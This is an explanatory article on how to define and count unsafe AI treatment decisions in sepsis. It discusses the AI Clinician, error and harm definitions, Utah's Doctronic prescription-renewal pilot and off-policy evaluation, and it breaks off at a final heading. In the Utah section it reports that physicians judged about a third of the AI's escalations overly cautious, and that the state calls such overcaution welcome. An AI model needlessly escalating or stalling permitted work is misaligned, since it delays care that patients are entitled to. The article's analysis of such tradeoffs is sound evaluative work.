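# Defining unsafe clinical decisions by AI when the right treatment is not known

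## Clinical decisions without an agreed right answer

Doctors and AI systems sometimes recommend treatments that endanger patients. To measure how often this happens, we first need a way to tell safe decisions from unsafe ones. This is fairly easy when medicine has a gold standard, an agreed correct answer to score decisions against. Many treatment decisions have no gold standard, so "unsafe" must be defined another way for them.

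Scan readings can be checked against a gold standard. After a radiologist or an image-reading program judges whether a shadow on a lung is cancer, a surgeon takes a piece of the tissue (a biopsy) and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Biopsies occasionally miss tumours, but whether the lung contained a tumour doesn't depend on how the scan was read. With a thousand scans and their biopsy results, researchers can work out the error rate by counting the readings that don't match the biopsies.

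Suppose a patient in intensive care weighs 70 kg, has an infection that has spread from the lungs, and still has low blood pressure after two litres of intravenous fluid. Over the next hour, the doctor can give more fluid, start a drug that raises blood pressure, do both, or wait, and must decide how much of each to give. No laboratory test will later show what the right amounts were. Whether the patient survives won't show it either, because dozens of similar decisions will follow and nobody can see how the same patient would have fared on a different dose.

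### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

This patient has sepsis, meaning that their organs are failing because the body's response to an infection is out of control. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year.

*Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) describes several causes that together lower blood pressure in sepsis. The lining of the blood vessels makes too much nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes the muscle in vessel walls. The veins, which hold roughly 70% of the blood, slacken, so less pressure drives the same volume of blood back to the heart. The vessels also leak fluid into the surrounding tissue, and in some patients the heart pumps weakly for about a week.

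Doctors have two main remedies, intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the circulation and stretches the heart a little more between beats, which makes each beat stronger, up to a point. The gain is often brief, and McMullan and Silversides note that the heart's output tends to return to its earlier level within an hour. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The usual one, norepinephrine, tightens veins as well as arteries, so it also pushes blood back to the heart, which is part of what fluid does. A doctor can therefore reach the same blood pressure with a lot of fluid and little of the drug, or the reverse.

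Two measurements guide the choice. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), and is used as a proxy for how well blood reaches the organs. Below about 60 mm Hg, according to Prescott and colleagues, the blood supply to organs falls as MAP falls. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins just before the heart. The guideline calls it a poor indicator of whether a patient will benefit from more fluid, although doctors have often used it to judge how full the circulation is.

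Fluid and vasopressors can each do harm if the patient gets too little or too much. Too little of either leaves the organs short of blood. Excess fluid seeps into the tissues, where it squeezes the smallest vessels and lengthens the distance oxygen has to travel. It can also fill the lungs and raise the pressure in the veins draining the kidneys, so that the kidneys make less urine. McMullan and Silversides point out that doctors often misread this low urine output as a sign that the patient needs more fluid. Too much vasopressor can disturb the heart's rhythm. A trial that compared a MAP target of 80–85 mm Hg with one of 65–70 found more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in the high-target group. But among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, those in the high-target group needed dialysis less often, by about ten percentage points.

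Two trials provide evidence that fluid can kill. In a trial in Zambia, adults with sepsis and low blood pressure who were treated under an aggressive protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, compared with 2 litres under usual care, and 48.1% of them died, compared with 33%. The protocol also included vasopressors and transfusions, so fluid may not explain all the extra deaths, and a hospital with few ventilators is less able to save a patient whose lungs fill with fluid. FEAST, a trial in more than 3,000 severely ill children with fever, better isolated the effect of fluid. About 10.5% of the children who received a rapid infusion died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not.

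### What the trials have and haven't settled

Between the extremes the evidence goes quiet. Three large trials in adults have compared more with less over the range that doctors commonly use.

The 65 trial, published in 2020, enrolled patients aged 65 or over in 65 British intensive care units. Their blood pressure had dropped because their blood vessels had widened, mostly from sepsis. In one group, doctors aimed for a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 60–65 mm Hg, an approach called permissive hypotension, to use less vasopressor. The other group received usual care. MAP averaged 67 mm Hg in the permissive group and 73 mm Hg in the usual-care group. After 90 days, 41.0% of the permissive group and 43.8% of the usual-care group had died. Permissive hypotension might therefore be better, but the trial could not show it. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level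 Treatment Effects*, a reanalysis of the trial, gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from nearly seven fewer deaths per hundred patients with permissive hypotension to one more.

CLASSIC (2022) compared restrictive with standard intravenous fluid therapy in adults with septic shock, the severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays low without vasopressors. All the patients had already received at least a litre of fluid. *Restrictive versus standard intravenous fluid therapy and NTproBNP in ICU patients*, a sub-study, describes the restrictive arm, in which doctors could give fluid only for severely poor circulation, to replace measured losses, to correct dehydration or abnormal blood salt levels, or to bring the day's intake up to one litre. McMullan and Silversides report that 42.3% of patients in the restrictive arm and 42.1% in the standard arm had died by 90 days.

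CLOVERS (2023) began its treatment protocol earlier in the illness, within four hours of a patient meeting the entry criteria, and followed it for 24 hours. According to *Molecular Phenotyping of Patients with Sepsis and Kidney Injury and Differential Response*, the liberal arm started with a recommended two litres of fluid and kept vasopressors for rescue. The restrictive arm used vasopressors first and kept fluid for rescue. Among 1,563 patients at 60 American centres, 14.0% of the restrictive group and 14.9% of the liberal group died before discharge home by day 90. *Advances in resuscitation and deresuscitation* gives a p value of 0.61 for this difference, which means that if the two strategies had the same effect on mortality, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 61% of the time.

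Near-identical death rates could mean that the amount of fluid hardly matters within this range, in which case the patient in the example has several right answers. They could also mean that some patients do better with less fluid and others with more, and the two effects cancel in the average. Each patient may then have a right answer that nobody knows how to find. CLOVERS hints at this second explanation. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* reports that among the trial's 196 patients with advanced kidney disease, 21.7% died under restriction and 39.4% under liberal fluid. Subtracting these patients from the trial's totals, and assuming the two arms were equal in size, gives death rates for everyone else of about 13% under restriction and 11% under liberal fluid. But the investigators looked at this subgroup after the fact and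 the numbers are small, so the result is a reason to suspect that the best dose differs between patients but a poor basis for choosing a dose.

The guideline writers had these trials in front of them. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) lists the recommendations that bear on the dose, each with a rating of the evidence:

| Decision | Recommendation | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
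|---|---|---|---|
| First fluid | At least 30 mL per kg of body weight within 3 hours | Conditional | Low |
| When to start a vasopressor | After the first fluid, if blood pressure stays low | Conditional | Very low |
| Blood pressure target | Initial MAP of 65 mm Hg rather than higher | Strong | Moderate |
| Target from age 65 | Initial MAP of 60–65 mm Hg rather than higher | Conditional | Low |
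| Further fluid if circulation is still poor | Either a liberal or a restrictive strategy | Conditional | Low |

Only one of the five recommendations is strong, and it sets a target blood pressure without specifying how much fluid and how much drug to use to reach it. Prescott and colleagues say that no prospective interventional study has compared different starting volumes in sepsis. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine read much the same literature and suggested *up to* 30 mL per kg, rather than treating that volume as a minimum. For a 70 kg patient, 30 mL per kg is 2.1 litres. A doctor who gives 2.5 litres at the outset therefore follows the first guideline but exceeds the European one, while a doctor who stops at 1.5 litres falls short of the first but stays within the European one.

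The recommendations also change. In 2021 the campaign advised a MAP of 65 mm Hg or higher for all adults with septic shock. A doctor who kept a 70-year-old's MAP at 62 mm Hg would have fallen short of that guideline but would meet the current one.

The guideline defines a conditional recommendation as one that most patients would want and a substantial proportion would not, and it adds that such recommendations are less likely to suit rigid performance metrics. Treating the guideline as the gold standard and counting each departure as an error would come close to using such a metric. Even so, the Zambian trial and FEAST are evidence that some treatment is too aggressive, and the guideline panel places most fluid-related injury at volumes over about 50 mL per kg, well above its own figure. There is no agreement on the right answer within a wide middle range, or on exactly where that range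 ends.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018 a group at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a system aimed at this gap that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Researchers have critically examined it so often since then that it makes a good running example, though it is now a historical one. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule that maps a patient's state to an action) to maximise the sum of rewards over a sequence of decisions.

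The system was built from the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis who were treated in intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system divides each record into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, which are clusters of patients with similar recorded data. The 25 possible actions combine one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, and include giving neither. The system uses the records to estimate how often a patient in state s who received dose combination a was in state s′ four hours later. The reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

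The program then works backwards from the ends of the records. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the value of a dose in a given state is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P is the estimated chance of moving to s′, the sum runs over all the states that could follow, and V(s′) is the value of the best available dose in s′. For a final state, V is simply the reward for survival or the penalty for death. The recommended dose is the one with the highest Q.

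The AI Clinician is trained on whether patients survived, because there is no gold standard for which dose was correct. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend this choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Critics had proposed rewarding good blood pressure in the short term. Komorowski and colleagues reply that in several trials, treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival, and that 90-day survival is what matters to patients. They concede that four-hour time steps are coarse for a condition in which blood pressure can collapse in minutes, and call this a trade-off with the data available.

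The designers also kept the system from recommending doses that doctors rarely gave. In 513 of the 750 states, its recommendation matched more than 5% of doctors' decisions. This is only modestly reassuring, because in the other 237 states, nearly a third, at most 5% of decisions matched. On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors in the records gave. The trials above don't firmly establish whether that is better or worse.

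Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician only on past records and wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Later work included an experiment in which doctors saw its suggestions for 24 patient scenarios, and a safety assessment by Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. There seems to be no published trial in which the AI Clinician or a direct successor guided doses at the bedside. More broadly, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, from May 2026, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

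### Error, hazard and harm

In everyday speech, "unsafe" can mean several different things. The World Health Organization's classification of patient-safety terms defines an error as either failing to carry out a plan as intended or using an incorrect plan. In sepsis, the first kind is much easier to identify than the second. If a doctor orders one dose of norepinephrine and a nurse sets the pump to ten times as much, the error is plain because the dose given can be checked against the order. Calling the doctor's order itself an error requires knowing that the dose was wrong, which the trials and guidelines leave open.

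Harm is injury to a patient caused by an action or omission. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines harm more broadly as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, but only injury to the patient matters for treatment decisions. The WHO distinguishes harm arising from health care from the effects of the underlying disease. The death of a patient with sepsis is therefore not by itself harm in this sense, because sepsis kills many people who receive excellent care.

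A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a MAP of 50 mm Hg with no vasopressor running. (ISO 14971 instead uses "hazard" for the potential source of harm and "hazardous situation" for a person's exposure to it.) Potential harm is the injury that could foreseeably follow if someone carried out a decision, whether or not it occurs. A patient with failing kidneys who receives four litres too much fluid has been exposed to serious potential harm, even if they leave hospital a week later with no injury. When an AI system has been tested only on old records, evaluators can assess only potential harm, because no one was treated on its recommendations.

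An error can also be one of commission, which is doing or recommending something that should not be done, or one of omission, which is failing to do or recommend something that should be. The distinction hardly applies to the AI Clinician, because giving nothing is one of its 25 actions and is evaluated in the same way as the other 24. At the bedside, one decision can contain both errors. A doctor who gives a third and fourth litre of fluid to a patient whose blood vessels have dilated, and starts no vasopressor, may be giving too much fluid and wrongly withholding the vasopressor. An evaluator who looks only at the drugs and fluids given will miss the omission.

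## Why counting unsafe decisions requires a definition

An unsafe-decision rate is the number of unsafe decisions divided by the number of decision points, the moments at which a doctor or an AI system chooses an action for one patient. Evaluators must define what counts as an unsafe decision and as a decision point before they can count either. Two careful evaluators who define "unsafe" differently can disagree about which of two systems is safer, even when they use the same records.

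### Two agents in the same thousand hours

In an invented example, two AI agents, X and Y, each recommend vasopressor doses for the same 1,000 patient-hours (a patient-hour is one patient in intensive care for one hour). In 100 of those hours, the patient's blood pressure is so low that any doctor would treat it. X leaves 20 of the 100 untreated and recommends a dangerous overdose once. Y leaves 5 untreated but recommends a dangerous overdose 10 times.

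An evaluator who counts every unsafe decision equally will find Y safer, because Y made 15 and X made 21. An evaluator who thinks an overdose is five times as bad as an hour without treatment will prefer X, because the weighted totals are 25 for X and 55 for Y.

| What the evaluator counts | X | Y | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unsafe decision, equally | 21 | 15 | Y |
| Every unsafe decision, overdoses five times | 25 | 55 | X |
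| Overdoses only | 1 | 10 | X |
| Untreated hours only | 20 | 5 | Y |

If one overdose counts as much as w untreated hours, X scores 20 + w and Y scores 5 + 10w. The scores are equal when w is 5/3, or about 1.7, and anyone who sets w higher should prefer X. A plain count is equivalent to setting w to 1, so it also involves a choice of weight.

The denominator also matters. X's 20 untreated hours are 2% of all hours and 20% of the hours with low blood pressure. The 2% figure makes the failures sound occasional, but X misses one in five of the hours in which a patient needs the drug. If X performed the same on a ward with sicker patients, where blood pressure is low in 300 of 1,000 hours, it would leave 60 hours untreated. The rate over all hours would triple to 6%, while the rate over hours with low blood pressure would stay at 20%.

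A rate over all hours depends on both how well the agent performs and how sick its patients are. A hospital manager still needs that rate to estimate how many untreated hours to expect next month, but the rate over hours at risk is better for comparing agents across hospitals. The overdose rate should be calculated over all 1,000 hours, because an agent can recommend too much vasopressor in any of them, including the 900 in which the patient may need none.

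### What an evaluator has to fix

Phrases in the example such as "so low that any doctor would treat it" leave most of the definition unspecified. With real records, an evaluator has to replace each one with a rule.

The rate of unsafe decisions depends first on which patient states count as at risk. The sepsis guideline's MAP targets range from 60 to 65 mm Hg, so an evaluator could reasonably define "low" as below 65 or below 60. Suppose MAP was between 60 and 65 in 40 of the 100 hours, including 16 of the 20 hours that X left untreated. X then leaves 20% of at-risk hours untreated if the threshold is 65, but only about 7% (4 of 60) if it is 60.

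The evaluator also has to list the actions that count as unsafe in those states, and a list of doses may not be enough. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician recommends a dose without taking account of the patient's earlier states. It could therefore recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor that doctors would usually avoid. The old and new doses might each be acceptable on their own, so the evaluator would need a rule about changes in dose to count the jump as unsafe.

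The definition also has to account for time. X's 20 untreated hours could belong to 20 patients who each waited an hour, or to one patient who waited 20 hours. A count of hours treats these as the same, although the second is far more dangerous for the patient. The evaluator also has to say how long a doctor or system may take to respond before a delay becomes an omission. The AI Clinician uses four-hour blocks, so an evaluator cannot score a one-hour delay.

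It is harder to settle which information an evaluator should use to judge whether a recommendation is unsafe. Habli and colleagues give the example of a patient's fluid loss that cannot be recorded electronically. A system that works from the record may recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged. An evaluator who uses only the recorded data may find that recommendation sensible, while one who also uses the bedside findings will call it dangerous. To judge whether the patient was in danger, an evaluator has to include the bedside findings, even if the system had no access to them.

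Counting omissions requires more agreement about treatment than counting overdoses does. An evaluator needs only an upper limit to call a dose too high, but must say that treatment was due, and by when, to call inaction unsafe. An evaluator might count only overdoses for this reason, but in the example that would leave out 20 of X's 21 unsafe decisions.

Evidence about how often an overdose or a delay injures patients can inform severity weights, but somebody still has to decide how bad a disturbed heart rhythm is compared with damaged kidneys. Habli and colleagues recommend that developers write a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. They note that writing one brings unstated assumptions and judgements about acceptable risk into the open. Anyone who publishes an unsafe-decision rate needs to state the assumptions and judgements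 behind it too, or readers can't tell which of the four rows in the table they are looking at.

### Agreement with doctors

Evaluators commonly avoid defining harm and assigning severity weights by measuring how often an AI system agrees with doctors. This requires only a doctor to review the cases. Utah is currently judging a medical AI system largely in this way.

Around the start of 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and the system can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The patient photographs the pill bottle or label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

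The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription renewal reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. One benchmark is the "physician concordance rate", the share of cases in which the reviewing physician agrees with the AI, but the agreement sets no figure that the system must reach.

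In May the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The system escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

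These figures are encouraging, but the headline rate depends on the denominator, as X's did. The 91% covers only the renewals that the system recommended. If reviewers assessed every escalation too, then out of 100 requests they withheld agreement from about 6 renewals and 9 escalations, which makes overall agreement about 85%. The 97% is also generous, because a second physician looked only at cases in which the first had withheld agreement, so the second review could only raise the rate.

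A more serious problem is that measuring safety by agreement counts a mistake as safe when the system and the physician both make it. A doctor who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Suppose a patient has developed one since the last prescription and doesn't mention it. The system approves the renewal, and the reviewing physician, relying on the information the system gathered, agrees. The renewal is counted as safe, even though the drug could cause a severe bleed.

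Measuring agreement with clinicians can also count cases where the AI did better as errors. Doctronic's proposal to the state describes a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, leaving about 95 mismatches. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them, or roughly 34 cases. An agreement score would record all 34 as errors by the AI. In the same study, the treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, the figure that Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* repeats. The agreement rate depends on whether diagnoses or treatment plans are compared, so even a measure of agreement needs a definition of what has to match.

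The measure also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns a blood thinner or vitamin D, both of which are on the list. Doctronic graded its disagreements by risk, and the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page for the pilot, reports that none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". Those grades are useful for the disputed cases, but they can't reveal the ulcer, because that case involved no disagreement. The same gap would matter much less for a separate Utah pilot that prescribes acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects.

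The escalations raise the choice between X and Y again. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a data sheet in which the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. In effect, the office gives a needless delay less weight than a wrongly approved renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would probably raise agreement on the escalated cases, but it could also approve more renewals that should have waited. An evaluator would need a severity weight to judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

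Low agreement with doctors is still a good reason to examine a system closely, and disputed cases are a sensible place to look for errors. Agreement is most useful as a measure where doctors are usually right and the AI makes different mistakes from theirs. Sepsis dosing doesn't meet these conditions because doctors disagree about it. The AI Clinician's agreement rate would measure how far it departs from usual practice, but not whether patients would be better off.

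### Choosing a comparator

Whether 91% agreement is good depends on how often doctors agree with one another. If two physicians reviewing the same renewals also agreed 91% of the time, the AI would be doing about as well as a colleague, but if they agreed 99% of the time, it would be doing much worse. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but gives no figures. The pilot's second opinions can't provide the rate of agreement between physicians, because physicians gave them only on cases that had already caused doubt. Measuring that rate properly would require two physicians to independently review the same random sample.

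Unsafe-decision rates need a comparator for the same reason. A hospital can't decide whether to use X just from knowing that it leaves 20% of low-pressure hours untreated. X may be an improvement if the hospital's doctors leave 30% untreated, but it is worse if they leave 5%.

A system can also be compared with an agent that never treats anyone. In the example, this agent would leave all 100 low-pressure hours untreated and cause no overdoses, for a score of 100. With equal weights, X and Y both do far better. But Y scores 5 + 10w, so it is worse than doing nothing if an overdose is more than 9.5 times as bad as an untreated hour. X is worse than doing nothing only if an overdose is more than 80 times as bad. Outperforming this agent is a minimal requirement, but the comparison can identify a system whose interventions do more harm than they prevent.

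A regulator can instead set a fixed limit, such as one overdose per 1,000 patient-hours. X just meets this limit and Y fails, regardless of how well doctors perform. A fixed limit protects patients even when usual care is poor, but someone has to justify the number and collect enough cases to test whether a system meets it. Even if 250 renewals contained no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

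The argument over Utah's pilot involves whether to judge the AI against usual care or a fixed standard. When the state considered whether to require access to patients' full medical records, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the system's information with what American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. Compared with that practice, a system that asks a few careful questions could look good and still miss the ulcer. The American College of Physicians wants "clear, independently validated evidence" of safety and effectiveness before the AI renews prescriptions on its own. That standard would apply even if doctors' own renewals turned out to be careless.

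An AI system and its comparator must be judged on the same decisions. Doctronic's system passes complicated cases to physicians, so the renewals it approves are probably easier than average. Comparing its error rate on those with doctors' error rate on all renewals would unfairly favor the system. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Oskowitz has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Agreement rates could never support that claim, because they treat the doctor's decision as correct and the system can at best match it.

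To find out whether a system is safer than doctors, evaluators have to judge both against a standard that doesn't depend on either. Festor and colleagues did this by applying the same safety rules to the AI Clinician's recommendations and to doctors' recorded doses. Utah is taking a step toward such a standard. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state's next renewal pilot, with the company August AI, will group drugs by risk and use third-party evaluators.

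## Why patient outcomes rarely show which decision was unsafe

Patient outcomes rarely show which decision was unsafe, although they seem to be a standard that favours neither the doctor nor the AI system. In sepsis, if patients who received a certain dose died more often than patients who didn't, it is often wrong to conclude that the dose was unsafe. The statistical methods meant to correct this error usually need far more records than hospitals have.

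### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the patients who are most likely to die. This can make a treatment look dangerous even when it helps, which is called confounding by indication. For example, if 100 patients have severe sepsis and 100 have mild sepsis, and doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases, the treated patients could have a higher death rate than the untreated ones even if the drug lowers the risk of death.

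| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 24 (24%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by ten percentage points in severe patients and by five in mild ones. Yet 42% of all treated patients die, compared with 24% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were already severely ill. An evaluator who saw only these overall rates would conclude that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death.

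A fair comparison is between patients of similar severity. If all 200 patients had received the drug, 50 severe and 10 mild patients would have died, or 30% of the total. If none had received it, 60 severe and 15 mild patients would have died, or 37.5%. These estimates are reliable only if, within each severity group, doctors didn't choose whom to treat based on anything else that affects survival.

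The same distortion can cause a learned policy to make bad recommendations. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis and noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients whose organs were failing most. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records included almost no similar patients left untreated, so the algorithm had many bad outcomes with treatment and hardly any without it. It therefore favoured the option that doctors had rarely tried.

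### Reasons that never reach the record

Analysts can hold severity fixed only if the record contains it. Doctors also act on things nobody records, such as the look of a patient's skin or a conversation with the family. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every factor that influenced both treatment and survival, so someone who knows the disease has to argue that it does.

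In a dispute over the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues (2019) plotted the blood pressure and drug doses of a single patient in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. For more than ten hours, the doctors had tolerated a mean arterial pressure of 50 mm Hg with little or no increase in vasopressor, which looks like a glaring omission on the numbers alone. Komorowski and colleagues, who built the AI Clinician, replied that external factors most probably explained it, such as an agreement between the doctors and the family not to escalate treatment, or a faulty pressure sensor. The omission is a serious error under some of these explanations but not others, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the patient's death which one applied, since patients who receive only comfort care die too.

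The recorded treatment may also differ from what the patient received, so an evaluator may blame a poor outcome on a dose that nobody gave. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) lists late charting, documentation mistakes and administrative coding as possible causes of the mismatch.

With simulated patients, researchers can hide a fact and still know the truth. In one experiment in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers removed diabetes status from the records of about a quarter of simulated sepsis patients. The policy they evaluated had a true value of −2.275, worse than the −1.799 of the policy that had generated the records. Because the records lacked important information, the researchers hadn't expected the evaluated policy to be the best one.

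### One death after many decisions

Three days of sepsis treatment, divided into four-hour blocks, involve 18 decisions. With 25 options each time, as in the AI Clinician, there are about 10²⁵ possible sequences, so two heavily treated patients will almost never receive the same one. Suppose a patient receives 17 sensible doses and one dangerous one, and dies three weeks later. The record shows the doses and the death, but not which dose, if any, contributed to it. Working out how much each action contributed to a result that comes only at the end is called credit assignment.

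The AI Clinician pools patients who were in the same state and attributes differences in their survival to the doses they received. This is sound if patients who share a state are alike in everything else that matters, which depends on how the designers define the states. To test how much the definition matters, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring doses, but most of the recommended doses changed even though the patients and deaths were the same in every run.

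Designers can ease the problem by adding rewards during treatment. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a formula that awards 15 points for survival and deducts 15 for death. It also deducts 0.125 for each point by which a patient's organ-failure score worsens, and up to 2 for a rise in lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. This formula provides feedback every four hours, but someone had to choose the weights, as in the comparison of agents X and Y.

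Some patients die whatever treatment they receive. In the table above, 12 of the 20 untreated severe patients died. If all 20 had received the drug, about 10 would have died. If the drug never kills anyone, withholding it caused about two of the 12 deaths, but the records don't show which two. As far as anyone could tell at the time, withholding it was equally unwise for all 20. Yet an evaluator who judged by outcome would mark 12 of these decisions unsafe and 8 safe, and a system trained on such labels would learn the same mistake. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, says treatments matter a great deal on average but calls their influence on individual outcomes "largely unknowable".

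### Off-policy evaluation

Even if outcomes can't show which decision was unsafe, they might show whether a whole policy is better or worse than what doctors do. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under one policy from records of patients treated under another. Importance sampling, a common method, gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy.

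The evaluator first estimates from the records how often doctors gave each dose a in each state s, written π_b(a | s). The new policy's probability of choosing that dose is π_e(a | s). For each decision in a patient's record, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of the dose actually given by the doctors' probability of it. Multiplying these ratios over the patient's whole stay gives the weight of patient i:

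w_i = Π_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes R_i, which in the AI Clinician's case are +100 for survival and −100 for death:

V = (1/N) × Σ w_i R_i

Suppose doctors gave the policy's recommended dose half the time at a patient's first decision and a quarter of the time at the second, and this patient received it both times. The patient's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8, because only one in eight such patients received this sequence and that one has to represent all eight.

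Importance sampling gives the right answer in the drug example. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, the evaluator gives each treated severe patient a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, each treated mild patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient a weight of zero. The weighted deaths are 40 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 60 out of 200, which is the correct 30%. But importance sampling can correct only for factors that are in the record. If severity is missing, doctors appear to treat half of all patients at random, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate goes back to the misleading 42%.

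### How the data run out

The AI Clinician is a deterministic policy, meaning it recommends a single dose in each state. In the formula, π_e is therefore 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise. One mismatch during the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero, even if the other 17 decisions agree.

If doctors have an independent 80% chance of matching the AI's policy at each of 18 steps, they match it throughout for 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients. If the chance is 30%, still far above the 4% expected from choosing randomly among 25 options, the share falls to about four in ten billion, too few for any hospital database to provide a useful sample.

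Evaluators measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², where w_i is the weight of patient i. A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size drops to about 3.9.

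Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of patients whose weight wasn't zero. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Even a policy of always giving the dose that doctors most often gave in each state matched only 167. The 25 patients also stayed in intensive care for an average of only about 15 hours (3.7 four-hour blocks), compared with more than two days (13 blocks) for the whole group, so the evaluation used patients with short stays to represent patients who stayed much longer.

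The problem persists in the newest work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1 out of 500 patients, both for a random policy and for one learned by a neural network. For the learned policy, one patient had 499.9 of the 500 units of weight, even though the researchers had capped extreme ratios at each step. They present these figures as background and also use a different estimator, but they caution that the values they report aren't treatment effects or changes in mortality.

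The usual alternative is to build a model that predicts the outcome of any dose in any state, then estimate the policy's performance with it. This uses every patient's record, but the evaluator has to trust the model's predictions even where data are scarce. Gottesman and colleagues scored the doctors' policy at about 30, on a scale where 50 would mean that no patient died. Their model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care unusually early. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with simulated sepsis patients in which importance sampling and a model both overrated a policy that performed poorly when researchers ran it in the simulator.

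### The dispute over learned sepsis policies

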